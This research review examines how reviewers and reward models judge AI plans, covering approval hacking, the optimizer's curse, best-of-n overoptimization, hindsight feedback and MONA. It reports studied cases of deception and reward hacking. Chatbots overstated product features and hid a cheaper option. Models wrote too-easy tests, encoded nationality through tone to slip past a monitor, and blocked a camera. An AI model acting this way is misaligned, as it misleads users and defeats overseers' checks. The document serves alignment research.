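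Balepur and colleagues found conditions that could allow approval hacking, but they did not observe it, because they did not train any planner on approval. The models that wrote the plans stayed the same throughout and were told to be brief and quick. Earlier RLHF may already have given them persuasive habits, but the study did not compare them with versions from before that training.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to plans much longer than three steps. In a long plan, the reviewer can overlook more and the planner has more features to adjust. But long plans may also differ in large, obvious ways, such as cost or the number of people they require, which a reviewer may judge quite well.

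### Plans that people judge better

People recognise good plans in some settings. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, compared plans from a language model with plans from a classical solver, a program that works on problems written in a formal planning language. Plan correctness was the main influence on both participants' evaluations of the plans and their trust in the planner, and the solver scored higher on both. A formal problem specifies exactly what each action does, so a reviewer can trace the plan without guessing about the world or the executor. That may explain why these participants did better than Planorama's users.

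Participants' trust did not always match how well they judged plans. The language model's explanations helped them evaluate plans more accurately but hardly affected their trust. When the model refined its plan, their trust tended to rise but their accuracy did not improve. The same model produced the refined plan, with no added planning ability. A visible round of revision could therefore be an exploitable cue, and a planner could add one with almost no effort.

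Involving people in planning does not seem to be enough for them to tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan and then executed it, and the researchers varied whether users took part in each stage. Users who took part could fix faulty plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. Their trust still did not reliably correspond to whether the outcome was right, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. In some tasks, users' changes made the plan worse.

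### Questioning a plan's assumptions

Making reviewers stop and think may help if they accept plausible plans too readily. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another and a set of irrelevant steps in the third. The other two had no planted errors.

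Participants first rated how ready the work was for use. One group then chose a step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors, and they counted accepting flawed work as overreliance.

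People who had looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who had considered a failed step (p = 0.008). They also had the lowest rate of overreliance of all four groups, but it was not statistically significantly lower than the control group's. Doing both exercises had no clear benefit either, though participants rated the combination most helpful.

A second analysis in the same paper casts some doubt even on these findings. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and it reverses the order of the groups. In the simple averages, people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the work contained an error. In the adjusted analysis, their accuracy is 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. Accuracy on tasks with planted errors also changes, from lower than on other tasks in the simple averages to higher in the adjusted analysis.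 The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the second analysis, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions exercise over no exercise. But the paper describes the two analyses as consistent and does not explain the reversal, so the benefit of the exercise remains unproven.

Unlike ordinary plan reviewers, participants also had the finished draft in front of them, which made their task easier. In twelve separate interviews, five people focused on the draft first and only four began with the plan. The researchers also planted each type of error in a different task, so the results cannot show whether missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones.

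The exercise could still help with plan B. A reviewer who selected the step about nightly backups and asked what it assumed might realise that somebody has to be able to restore them. This works only because plan B has a step that depends on the missing one, and if the plan didn't mention backups, the reviewer would have no such step to select.

### Plans that change the actions but not the result

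A reviewer who correctly predicts what an executor will do may still not predict whether it will succeed. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, studied how plans affect AI agents that use software tools. No human reviewers took part. They chose 160 tasks, mostly simulated customer service, in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. For each task they wrote pairs of plans that were identical except for which lookup came first, and also ran the agent without a plan.

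Switching the priority changed the agent's choice by 67 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Yet removing the plan altogether sometimes made little difference. In one group of retail tasks, the agent looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The effect of switching plans is the sum of two differences:

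(A-first plan − B-first plan) = (A-first plan − no plan) + (no plan − B-first plan)

For these tasks, the breakdown is 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. An investigator who only removed the A-first plan would have concluded that the agent barely responded to plans, when it was doing what it would have done anyway. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. A company that carries out only the plan its reviewer chose may likewise succeed for reasons that have little to do with the plan.

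The researchers then had agents complete 40 tasks, for 1,080 full runs. With a plan, success rates ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one. In the customer-service tasks, none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The largest drop came from only twelve office, travel and banking tasks, where one model succeeded every time without a plan and 80.6% of the time with one of the plans.

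Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which either order was acceptable, so large differences in success between the two plans would have been surprising, and these results do not show that plans are generally useless. They do show that a conspicuous difference between two plans can reliably change what the executor does while hardly affecting the outcome. A reviewer may spend most of her attention on such a difference because it is easy to see.

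It can be even harder to foresee what an executor will do without instructions. When Li and colleagues reversed the order in which a customer's records appeared, the first choice of an agent without a plan shifted by 63 to 98 points, but the order made almost no difference when a plan specified which record to look up. Plan B for the database has no instruction about a recovery test, so an AI agent carrying it out would fall back on its default, and whether it ran the test might depend on something as trivial as the order of items in a list.

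## What happens when reviewers choose from many candidate plans

A reviewer who can barely tell which of two plans is better may still choose well by picking her favorite from a hundred. A larger set is more likely to include an excellent plan, but also more likely to include one she badly overrates. Which effect matters more depends on how her errors are spread across the plans.

### The optimizer's curse

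*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options without bias, and then pick the one with the highest estimate, should expect it to be worth less than they estimated.

To see how large the disappointment is, let *V* be a plan's true value and *E* the reviewer's error, so that the rating is *S* = *V* + *E*. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, so an average plan has a value of zero. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of *N* ratings is then *m* × sd(*S*) on average. As in the earlier formula for a single rating, the part that reflects true value is, on average, var(*V*)/var(*S*), and the rest is error. Therefore

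expected value of the chosen plan = *m* × var(*V*) / sd(*S*)

expected overrating of the chosen plan = *m* × var(*E*) / sd(*S*)

The table gives both in standard deviations of true value. The errors vary as much as the plans' values do in the middle columns, and three times as much in the last two.

| Candidates | *m* | Value, equal error | Overrating, equal error | Value, triple error | Overrating, triple error |
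|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

A reviewer whose errors in rating plans vary as much as the plans' true quality picks the better of two random plans 75% of the time. If the errors are three times as large, this falls to 60%. Both reviewers choose better plans on average when they have more candidates. Planorama's users picked the better plan 52% of the time in maths. At that accuracy, a reviewer's favourite among a hundred plans would on average be only 0.16 standard deviations better than a random plan.

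Selection helps in every row, but the reviewer's expectations become less and less realistic. With triple error and a hundred candidates, the winning plan looks 7.9 standard deviations better than average but is actually 0.8 better. Choosing it is still right, but a company that sets its budget and deadline by the rating will probably exceed both. This may be one reason large projects so often cost more than proposed.

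The disappointment also depends on how much the options differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values lie one unit apart, it is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the disappointment almost disappears. The curse is therefore strongest among plans of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

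### Plans that are hard to judge

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards the average, and to move less reliable estimates further. This is the kind of correction that turned a rating of 80 into an expected quality of 65. The remedy changes the ranking only if some plans are harder to judge than others.

Suppose the reviewer judges fifty of the hundred plans with equal error because they are specific, and the other fifty with triple error because they are vague. The two groups are equally good on average, and she doesn't systematically favour either. The top-rated plan will still almost always be a vague one, because the ratings of vague plans vary much more, and its expected value will be about 0.71. If she discarded the vague plans unread and chose the top-rated specific one, its expected value would be 1.59.

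A planner can therefore gain from random errors if it can influence their size. In this example, vagueness does not raise a plan's average rating, but it makes the plan more likely to be rated highest among many candidates. Training that reinforces only the winner would therefore favour vague plans, whereas training on each plan's rating separately would not.

### When the top-rated plan is worse than a random one

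So far, error has been independent of value. If the two are related but still jointly normal, the expected value of the chosen plan becomes

*m* × (var(*V*) + cov(*V*, *E*)) / sd(*S*)

This is negative when cov(*V*, *E*) is less than −var(*V*). The top-rated plan is then worse on average than one picked at random, and it gets worse as candidates are added. This can happen only if the errors vary more than the values do, so it doesn't affect reviewers whose errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

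The database example can be turned into such a case. Suppose the variance in plan value is 1, with 0.75 coming from differences in how many precautions the plans omit and 0.25 from merits that the reviewer judges correctly. Omissions that lower a plan's value by one point raise its rating by one point, because the plan becomes shorter and finishes sooner, so they add two points to the reviewer's error. The ratings also contain random noise with a variance of 1. Then var(*E*) is 4, cov(*V*, *E*) is −1.5 and sd(*S*) is 1.41. The expected value of the top-rated plan is −0.20 with two candidates, −0.54 with ten and −0.89 with a hundred. With a hundred candidates, its expected rating is nevertheless 3.5.

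Selection does harm only if leaving something out makes a plan more attractive to reviewers. If they failed to notice whether a plan has a recovery test, the test would not affect the ratings, and selection would neither favour nor penalise plans without it. The planner also has to offer candidates that differ more in what they leave out than in the merits that reviewers judge well. It could do this without any intention to mislead, for example by discarding drafts with visible faults. The remaining drafts would look equally competent, and they would differ mostly in things that reviewers either can't see or actually prefer.

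In this example, the reviewer would pick the better of two random plans only 38% of the time. People in Planorama were close to chance and not clearly below it, but the study's reward models had roughly this accuracy when predicting which plan would help an AI agent. A judge with this accuracy would tend to choose worse plans when shown more candidates.

### Rare but enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, where the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when someone accepts only outputs rated above some threshold and keeps raising it. The paper assumes that the error in a rating is independent of the output's true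 value. If the error has sufficiently light tails and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted outputs grows without limit. If the error has heavy tails and value has much lighter ones, the expected value falls back to the average for all outputs, because an extreme rating almost always comes from an extreme error.

For example, suppose a reviewer judges 99% of plans perfectly and overrates the other 1%, each by a different, enormous amount. She picks the better of two random plans about 99% of the time. The expected value of her favourite is 1.39 with ten candidates, 0.92 with a hundred and practically zero with a thousand. Among a thousand plans, there is almost certain to be at least one that she overrates. She does best with a little over twenty candidates. With a hundred, the reviewer in the table who is right only 75% of the time would choose much better plans than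 she does. Accuracy on pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how well someone will choose from a long list.

This result can also occur without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality and follow a normal distribution where they occur at all. The evaluator judges unusually good and bad outputs without error but makes large errors about middling ones. The highest ratings then go to overrated middling outputs, and raising the threshold far enough again selects outputs that are no better than average. Reviewers of plans might well make similar errors if they recognise brilliant and disastrous plans but have trouble ranking those in between.

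Kwa and colleagues also examined scores from two publicly available reward models on tens of thousands of random texts and on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. This is only moderately reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof. The tests also don't cover human reviewers of plans, whose largest errors probably come from overlooking disasters. In those cases the error is large because the plan's value is so low, which violates the assumption that error and value are independent.

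### Best-of-n selection with reward models

Best-of-*n* means generating *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Most experiments on it use a reward model as the reviewer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then took the response that a small model scored highest out of as many as 60,000 and checked how the large model scored it. As *n* grew, the large model's score rose and then fell.

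To describe the curve, they measured how far selection moves the output away from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-*n* this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. If *d* is its square root,

gain in true score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If the best number of candidates were ten, the whole gain would be gone at about 740.

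Independent normal errors can't produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and quality were related in this experiment, though they acknowledge that its reward models may have had heavy tails.

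The experiment measured how far a reward model departs from the rater it imitates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure the gap between a rater's approval and what people want. When a person reads all the plans, no reward model is involved, so the curve applies directly only where a reward model chooses the plan or draws up the shortlist. Gao and colleagues also found that the small reward model overestimated the responses of a larger language model by about as much as those of a smaller one. This is mildly encouraging about more capable planners, but they compared only two sizes of language model and considered neither capable of deliberately manipulating the score.

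Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and falls similarly under training methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), small reward models chose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True quality often rose and then fell, and some reward models' scores conflicted with true quality so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

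Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that any bounded measure of true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This seems too strong. Suppose the reviewer who overrates 1% of plans overrates each of them by the same large amount. The expected value of her choice is 1.39 with ten candidates, 1.09 with a hundred and about 1.5 with a thousand, because by then there are around ten overrated plans and she picks the best of them. True quality therefore rises, falls and then rises again. A developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, or that an early peak is the highest.

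Khalaf and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend much on the theorem. They also study a softer form of selection, which usually picks high-scoring responses but not always the top one. They advise favoring high scores more strongly only while, among the responses the method tends to pick, the higher-scoring ones are still better on average. In a test where they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of responses, this raised true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-*n* once there were about fifty candidates. But the method needs a sample of responses whose true quality is known, which nobody has for most plans.

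*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes pessimism, lowering the scores of responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. In planning, this may also penalize good plans that are unusual, and a pessimistic judge would probably have marked down AlphaGo's famous move too.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-*n*. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than a random one from the same model. They prove that best-of-*n* does as well as any method can if the reward model usually ranks pairs correctly and the developer chooses *n* well. Too large an *n* still does harm, so they also offer a variant whose win rate provably doesn't decline as candidates are added.

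The win rate is a reasonable measure for chat but less suitable for plans, because it ignores how much is lost in a bad case. Plan B for the database might have a 90% win rate against plan A because it finishes sooner nine times out of ten, but lose the customers' records the tenth time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection a given amount of human judgement can support in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the true gain at the best number of candidates. In their theory, this peak gain grows with the square root of the log of the number of comparisons, and the number of candidates worth considering grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If the gain followed the square-root law exactly, doubling the gain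 from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴).

The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well when the comparisons had no noise, and very slightly better when they did. The comparisons also came from a large reward model instead of people. Still, the result suggests that a company whose reviewers have compared a few hundred migration plans shouldn't use a reward model trained on those comparisons to choose among a million drafts.

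### Do plans really offer more candidates?

Selection pressure depends on how many distinct plans the planner searches, not on how many are possible. The number of possible plans grows very fast with length. If each of fourteen steps can be done in three ways, there are almost 4.8 million plans. Possible answers are numerous too, and Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, far too many to search. These counts are poor measures of selection pressure because most possible texts and plans are worthless variants that no planner would propose.

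If errors are normally distributed, going from a hundred plans to 4.8 million raises *m* only from 2.5 to about 5.2. Drafts from a single planner also tend to resemble one another. If 90% of the variance in both value and error were common to all its drafts for a given task, a hundred drafts would offer less choice than three independent plans. This similarity limits both the benefit of selection and the overrating, and is one reason Drexler proposes using a variety of generative models in an open agency.

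Instead of sampling many plans, a planner can also revise one draft repeatedly, keeping every change that raises the draft's predicted approval. It may then reach plans it would almost never have written at first. Gao and colleagues note a similar difference between best-of-*n*, which stays close to what a model would write anyway, and reinforcement learning, which starts each step from the result of the last and can move much further.

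In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the extreme case of an agent so capable that it finds the best possible strategy according to a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. Under their assumptions, this strategy leads to a worse result than one chosen with no information, unless the measure contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Their example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent acting at random would do little harm because it couldn't write a change that the engineers would accept, but a highly capable agent could find ways to score well that damage the grid. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

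Their measure is fixed and contains no information about the particular environment beyond what the designers' preferences reveal. This description fits a reward model better than a human reviewer, who can learn about the company's systems and ask about anything odd in the plan. So it matters a good deal whether most of the candidates have to satisfy a reward model or a human reviewer.

### Search that the reviewer does not see

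The three plans a reviewer reads may have been selected from a hundred drafts. Sriraman and Block describe selection by reward model as standard practice, so it would not be unusual to generate many drafts and return only those that a reward model scores highest. If the model accurately predicts the reviewer's ratings, she ends up with the plan she would have rated highest of all hundred. In the case of equal error, that plan's expected value and expected overrating are both 1.77, the same as if she had read every draft.

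This saves her a lot of reading, but it makes Smith and Winkler's remedy hard to apply. When the errors in the ratings vary as much as the drafts' true quality, she should move each rating halfway toward the average for all the drafts, which is zero. But she sees only the three finalists, whose ratings average about 3.1. If she uses that average instead, she will lower the winner's rating from 3.5 to 3.3, although its expected value is 1.8.

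Filtering by predicted approval also removes useful comparisons. If the reviewer tends to prefer shorter plans, the filter will drop plan A before she can see it and be reminded of the recovery test. The planner may still write plans like A all the time, so an investigator who looked only for changes in its drafts would find nothing wrong.

The result is different if the planner filters by its own estimate of success. Suppose this estimate also has equal error, independent of the reviewer's, and the planner passes on the three drafts it rates highest out of a hundred. The plan the reviewer picks then has an expected value of about 1.9 and an expected overrating of only 0.7. The improvement is much greater in the example where omissions attract approval. The expected value there is −0.89 when the shortlist is based on predicted approval and about 1.4 when it is based on the planner's own estimate.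 The reviewer's tastes are just as misguided in both cases, but she can't do much damage when choosing among three good plans.

The three plans may look equally polished in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell from reading them which filter the planner used or how many drafts it discarded. The operator can record both, and could also add a few randomly chosen drafts to the shortlist. Random drafts would give the reviewer a better idea of the average draft and might bring back a plan with a recovery test. They help only if training on approval has not already changed the planner's first drafts.

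## Approval given before the consequences are known

A reviewer predicts how a plan will turn out partly from her own experience and partly from the information in the plan. If developers train the planner on her approval, it can get more approval either by writing plans that will turn out better or by writing plans that only make her think they will.

People seem to forecast how work will turn out even when nobody asks them to. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to go badly.

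### Foresight value and hindsight value

The problem has a fairly precise statement in the work of Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They compare two ways of valuing an AI system's advice. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, and let *U*(*s*) be the benefit that a person can expect if *s* is the true state, given what she will do after reading the advice. Then

foresight value = sum over all *s* of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

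expected hindsight value = sum over all *s* of *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability the person assigns to *s* after reading the advice, and *P*(*s*) is its probability under a world model that was not given the advice. Foresight value is therefore the gain she expects, and hindsight value is the gain she would find, on average, after the consequences had occurred.

In the database example, suppose plan B is worth 20 points if the company can restore its backups and 10 if it can't. A reviewer who thinks the chances are even gives the plan a foresight value of 15. If the paragraph about nightly backups raises her estimate to 95%, the foresight value rises to 19.5. If the real chance is 70%, the expected hindsight value is 17 whether or not the plan contains the paragraph. Training on foresight would reward the planner for adding the paragraph, while training on hindsight would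 reward only changes that make the migration go better.

Advice still affects a rating given in hindsight, because it influences what the person does. A chatbot that talks a customer into buying the wrong television scores badly once the customer finds out. Liang and colleagues also distinguish the problem of approving something before its consequences are known from that of evaluators who can't see everything an AI system has done. A reviewer might see every word of a plan and still expect the wrong results from it.

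### Training chatbots on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise customers of an online shop, recommend restaurants or help people choose an online course. In each conversation, a customer with a firm requirement picks one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, and the chatbot's information lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer can learn about the features only by asking the chatbot.

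A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable item gets −1. For a suitable item, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. For instance, someone who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when a suitable one costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, gave the feedback. It played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each and said which service it preferred. For immediate feedback, it gave its preference straight after deciding what to buy. For hindsight feedback, it first received information about how its purchases had turned out. This information was limited in the main version, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting and used them to train smaller chatbots,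 with seven or eight billion parameters.

Immediate feedback produced clear approval hacking. As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. One shop chatbot trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Utility can't go below −1, and only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of its simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

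The chatbots trained on immediate feedback mostly exaggerated good features and played down bad ones. One told a customer that the cheapest television, at $1,010, had 8K resolution, although the information the chatbot had didn't specify the resolution. The version trained on hindsight feedback correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, lowered utility to −0.51. PPO lowered it further, perhaps because it keeps generating new responses and can find more ways to get high scores from the reward model.

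Some of the damage also appeared outside shopping. On a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise invented answers to questions, the original model was right 57% of the time. Its accuracy was 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 58% after training on hindsight. This is modest evidence that a model can carry what it learned from one kind of approval into another task, although the benchmark questions are much closer to shopping advice than to multi-step plans.

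Training with partial hindsight still rewarded one kind of deception. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three options definitely had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable one. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues attribute this kind of deception to the customer learning nothing about the other items. A company that sees only the results of the plan it chose likewise learns nothing about the other plans, so a planner trained on those results could be rewarded for hiding a better alternative.

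### What people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and received answers that the chatbot had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

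| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better, on average, to buy nothing, but the first ratings alone would have given a shop no reason to prefer the other chatbot. The first ratings had no detectable correlation with utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they did correlate with utility for the other one.

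The differences are large, but the reported p-values, some below one in ten million, overstate the certainty. The tests treat the 200 people as independent, but everyone with the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same prepared answers, so the study is closer to a comparison of ten scenarios. It also didn't include the chatbot from before training, so the evidence that immediate feedback made advice worse comes from the simulations.

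The simulations can be trusted only as far as Llama-3.1-70B behaves like a customer. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's every time. The model also made the same purchasing decisions in 95% of cases. These results are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still match all ten about one time in nine.

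The larger limitation is that nothing happened between the two ratings. The study took participants about five minutes, and the "outcome" was a fact that had been in the chatbot's table from the start, so no other cause could intervene. A customer who learns that a television lacks 8K resolution knows at once that the advice was bad, but a company that loses data eight months after a migration may not know that the advice it followed was bad.

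### Asking again two days later

The abstract of an earlier version of *RLHS* attributes the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". Whether delay alone improves ratings is less clear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a real delay, using a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot and asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

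Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings changed in 23 conversations and fell in 20 of them, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence even for trust, because the study had eight participants and didn't correct for testing five rating scales. It also had no group that rated twice without a related event in between, and one participant said the repeated questions themselves had made her more critical.

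The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues what ChatGPT said about a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject. Both had learned something in the meantime. Participants also had to remember what they had asked and which parts of the answer they had used. They had to remember this for only two days, compared with the months between choosing a migration plan and needing a backup. If a reviewer has learned nothing relevant by then, her second judgement will still be made in foresight, but she will remember less.

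### Simulating the outcome of a long plan

A good simulation could give reviewers hindsight without making them wait for the real consequences. It would have to do much more than the shop simulation, which only had to check a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the circumstances.

The simulation first has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if someone compares two courses of action after *N* steps, the error from ignoring everything later is at most

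γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose a migration produces between 0 and 1 points of benefit per week, and each week counts 98% as much as the last. The benefits of two plans can then differ by at most 50 points in total. A comparison after four weeks could still be wrong by about 45 points, and one after two years by about 6. These are worst cases, but plan B is a plan whose faults appear late.

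The simulation also has to include rare events. If the company has a 10% chance of needing to restore its data, plan B will usually turn out well in a single simulated run. There is a 35% chance that even ten runs will include no restore, and it takes 44 runs to reduce that chance below 1%. Simulating the emergency deliberately would take fewer runs, but someone would have to think of it first, and a reviewer who did could simply ask for a recovery test.

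The simulated executor should resemble the real one. The simulation should cover the rejected plans too, or the planner can hide better alternatives, as the dishwasher chatbot did.

Above all, the planner must not be able to influence the simulator. If the planner's claim that the backups are reliable shapes the simulation, reviewers will see a future in which the backups are reliable, and the claim will look like evidence. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They argue that the chatbot then has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, even if the world model makes mistakes. Their results give this some support. When they simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, utility after PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

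This separation is harder with plans. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, so the simulator can ignore the conversation. But a simulator can't work out what a plan will do without reading it. An operator could strip out the explanations and assurances and pass on only the actions, preferably in a fixed format. That would remove plan B's paragraph on risks, though the planner would still choose the actions.

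A planner can also exploit a simulator's mistakes without influencing them. If restoring a backup always works in the simulator, it will overrate every plan that omits a restore test, and training will favour such plans. In the shop, the planner had only four possible decisions, so it had few chances to do this. With hundreds of possible migration plans, the simulator's errors create the same selection problem as a reviewer's errors do.

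### Training on foresight alone

Farquhar and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of hindsight feedback. Their method, which gives the paper *MONA* its name, is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step so as to maximise

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

With MONA, the agent instead maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

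The overseer is the person or system that rates the agent's steps. Its approval of a step reflects how useful it expects the step to be later, but must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, provided the overseer can see why the preparation is useful.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. The methods differed in whether training let rewards from later steps reinforce earlier ones.

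In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It earned one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA-trained model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

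In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, whereas the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. In one summary, the model presented a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with suspicion. With MONA, the model made about the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect.

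The third was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while a MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to perform well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the job without cheating.

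These environments were built to make cheating possible, and the first two had only two steps. They show that the method can work, but give little idea of how often ordinary training would produce such strategies in real planning.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, they had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and they used the result as the approval for writing that summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to it. MONA's protection therefore disappeared even though the agent wasn't cooperating with a later version of itself.

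### What MONA requires of the overseer

MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise a multi-step exploit. But she does have to predict reasonably well which steps will be useful, and judge each step without being deceived by it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy or other hacking within a single step, and they advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

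This seriously limits MONA's usefulness for choosing among plans. If a planner submits a complete fourteen-step plan and gets one rating, the plan counts as a single step in training, so MONA would add no protection against a persuasive paragraph about backups. Ordinary RLHF on whole responses already resembles MONA, since the rater judges one output before seeing any consequences.

A company could apply MONA more usefully by having the overseer approve each stage as the work proceeds. When the planner proposes switching customers to the new database, the overseer can look at what has happened so far and notice that nobody has restored a backup. She is more likely to catch the omission this way than by reading plan B in advance. She still has to know that the test matters, and the company loses some of the convenience of choosing a complete plan at the start.

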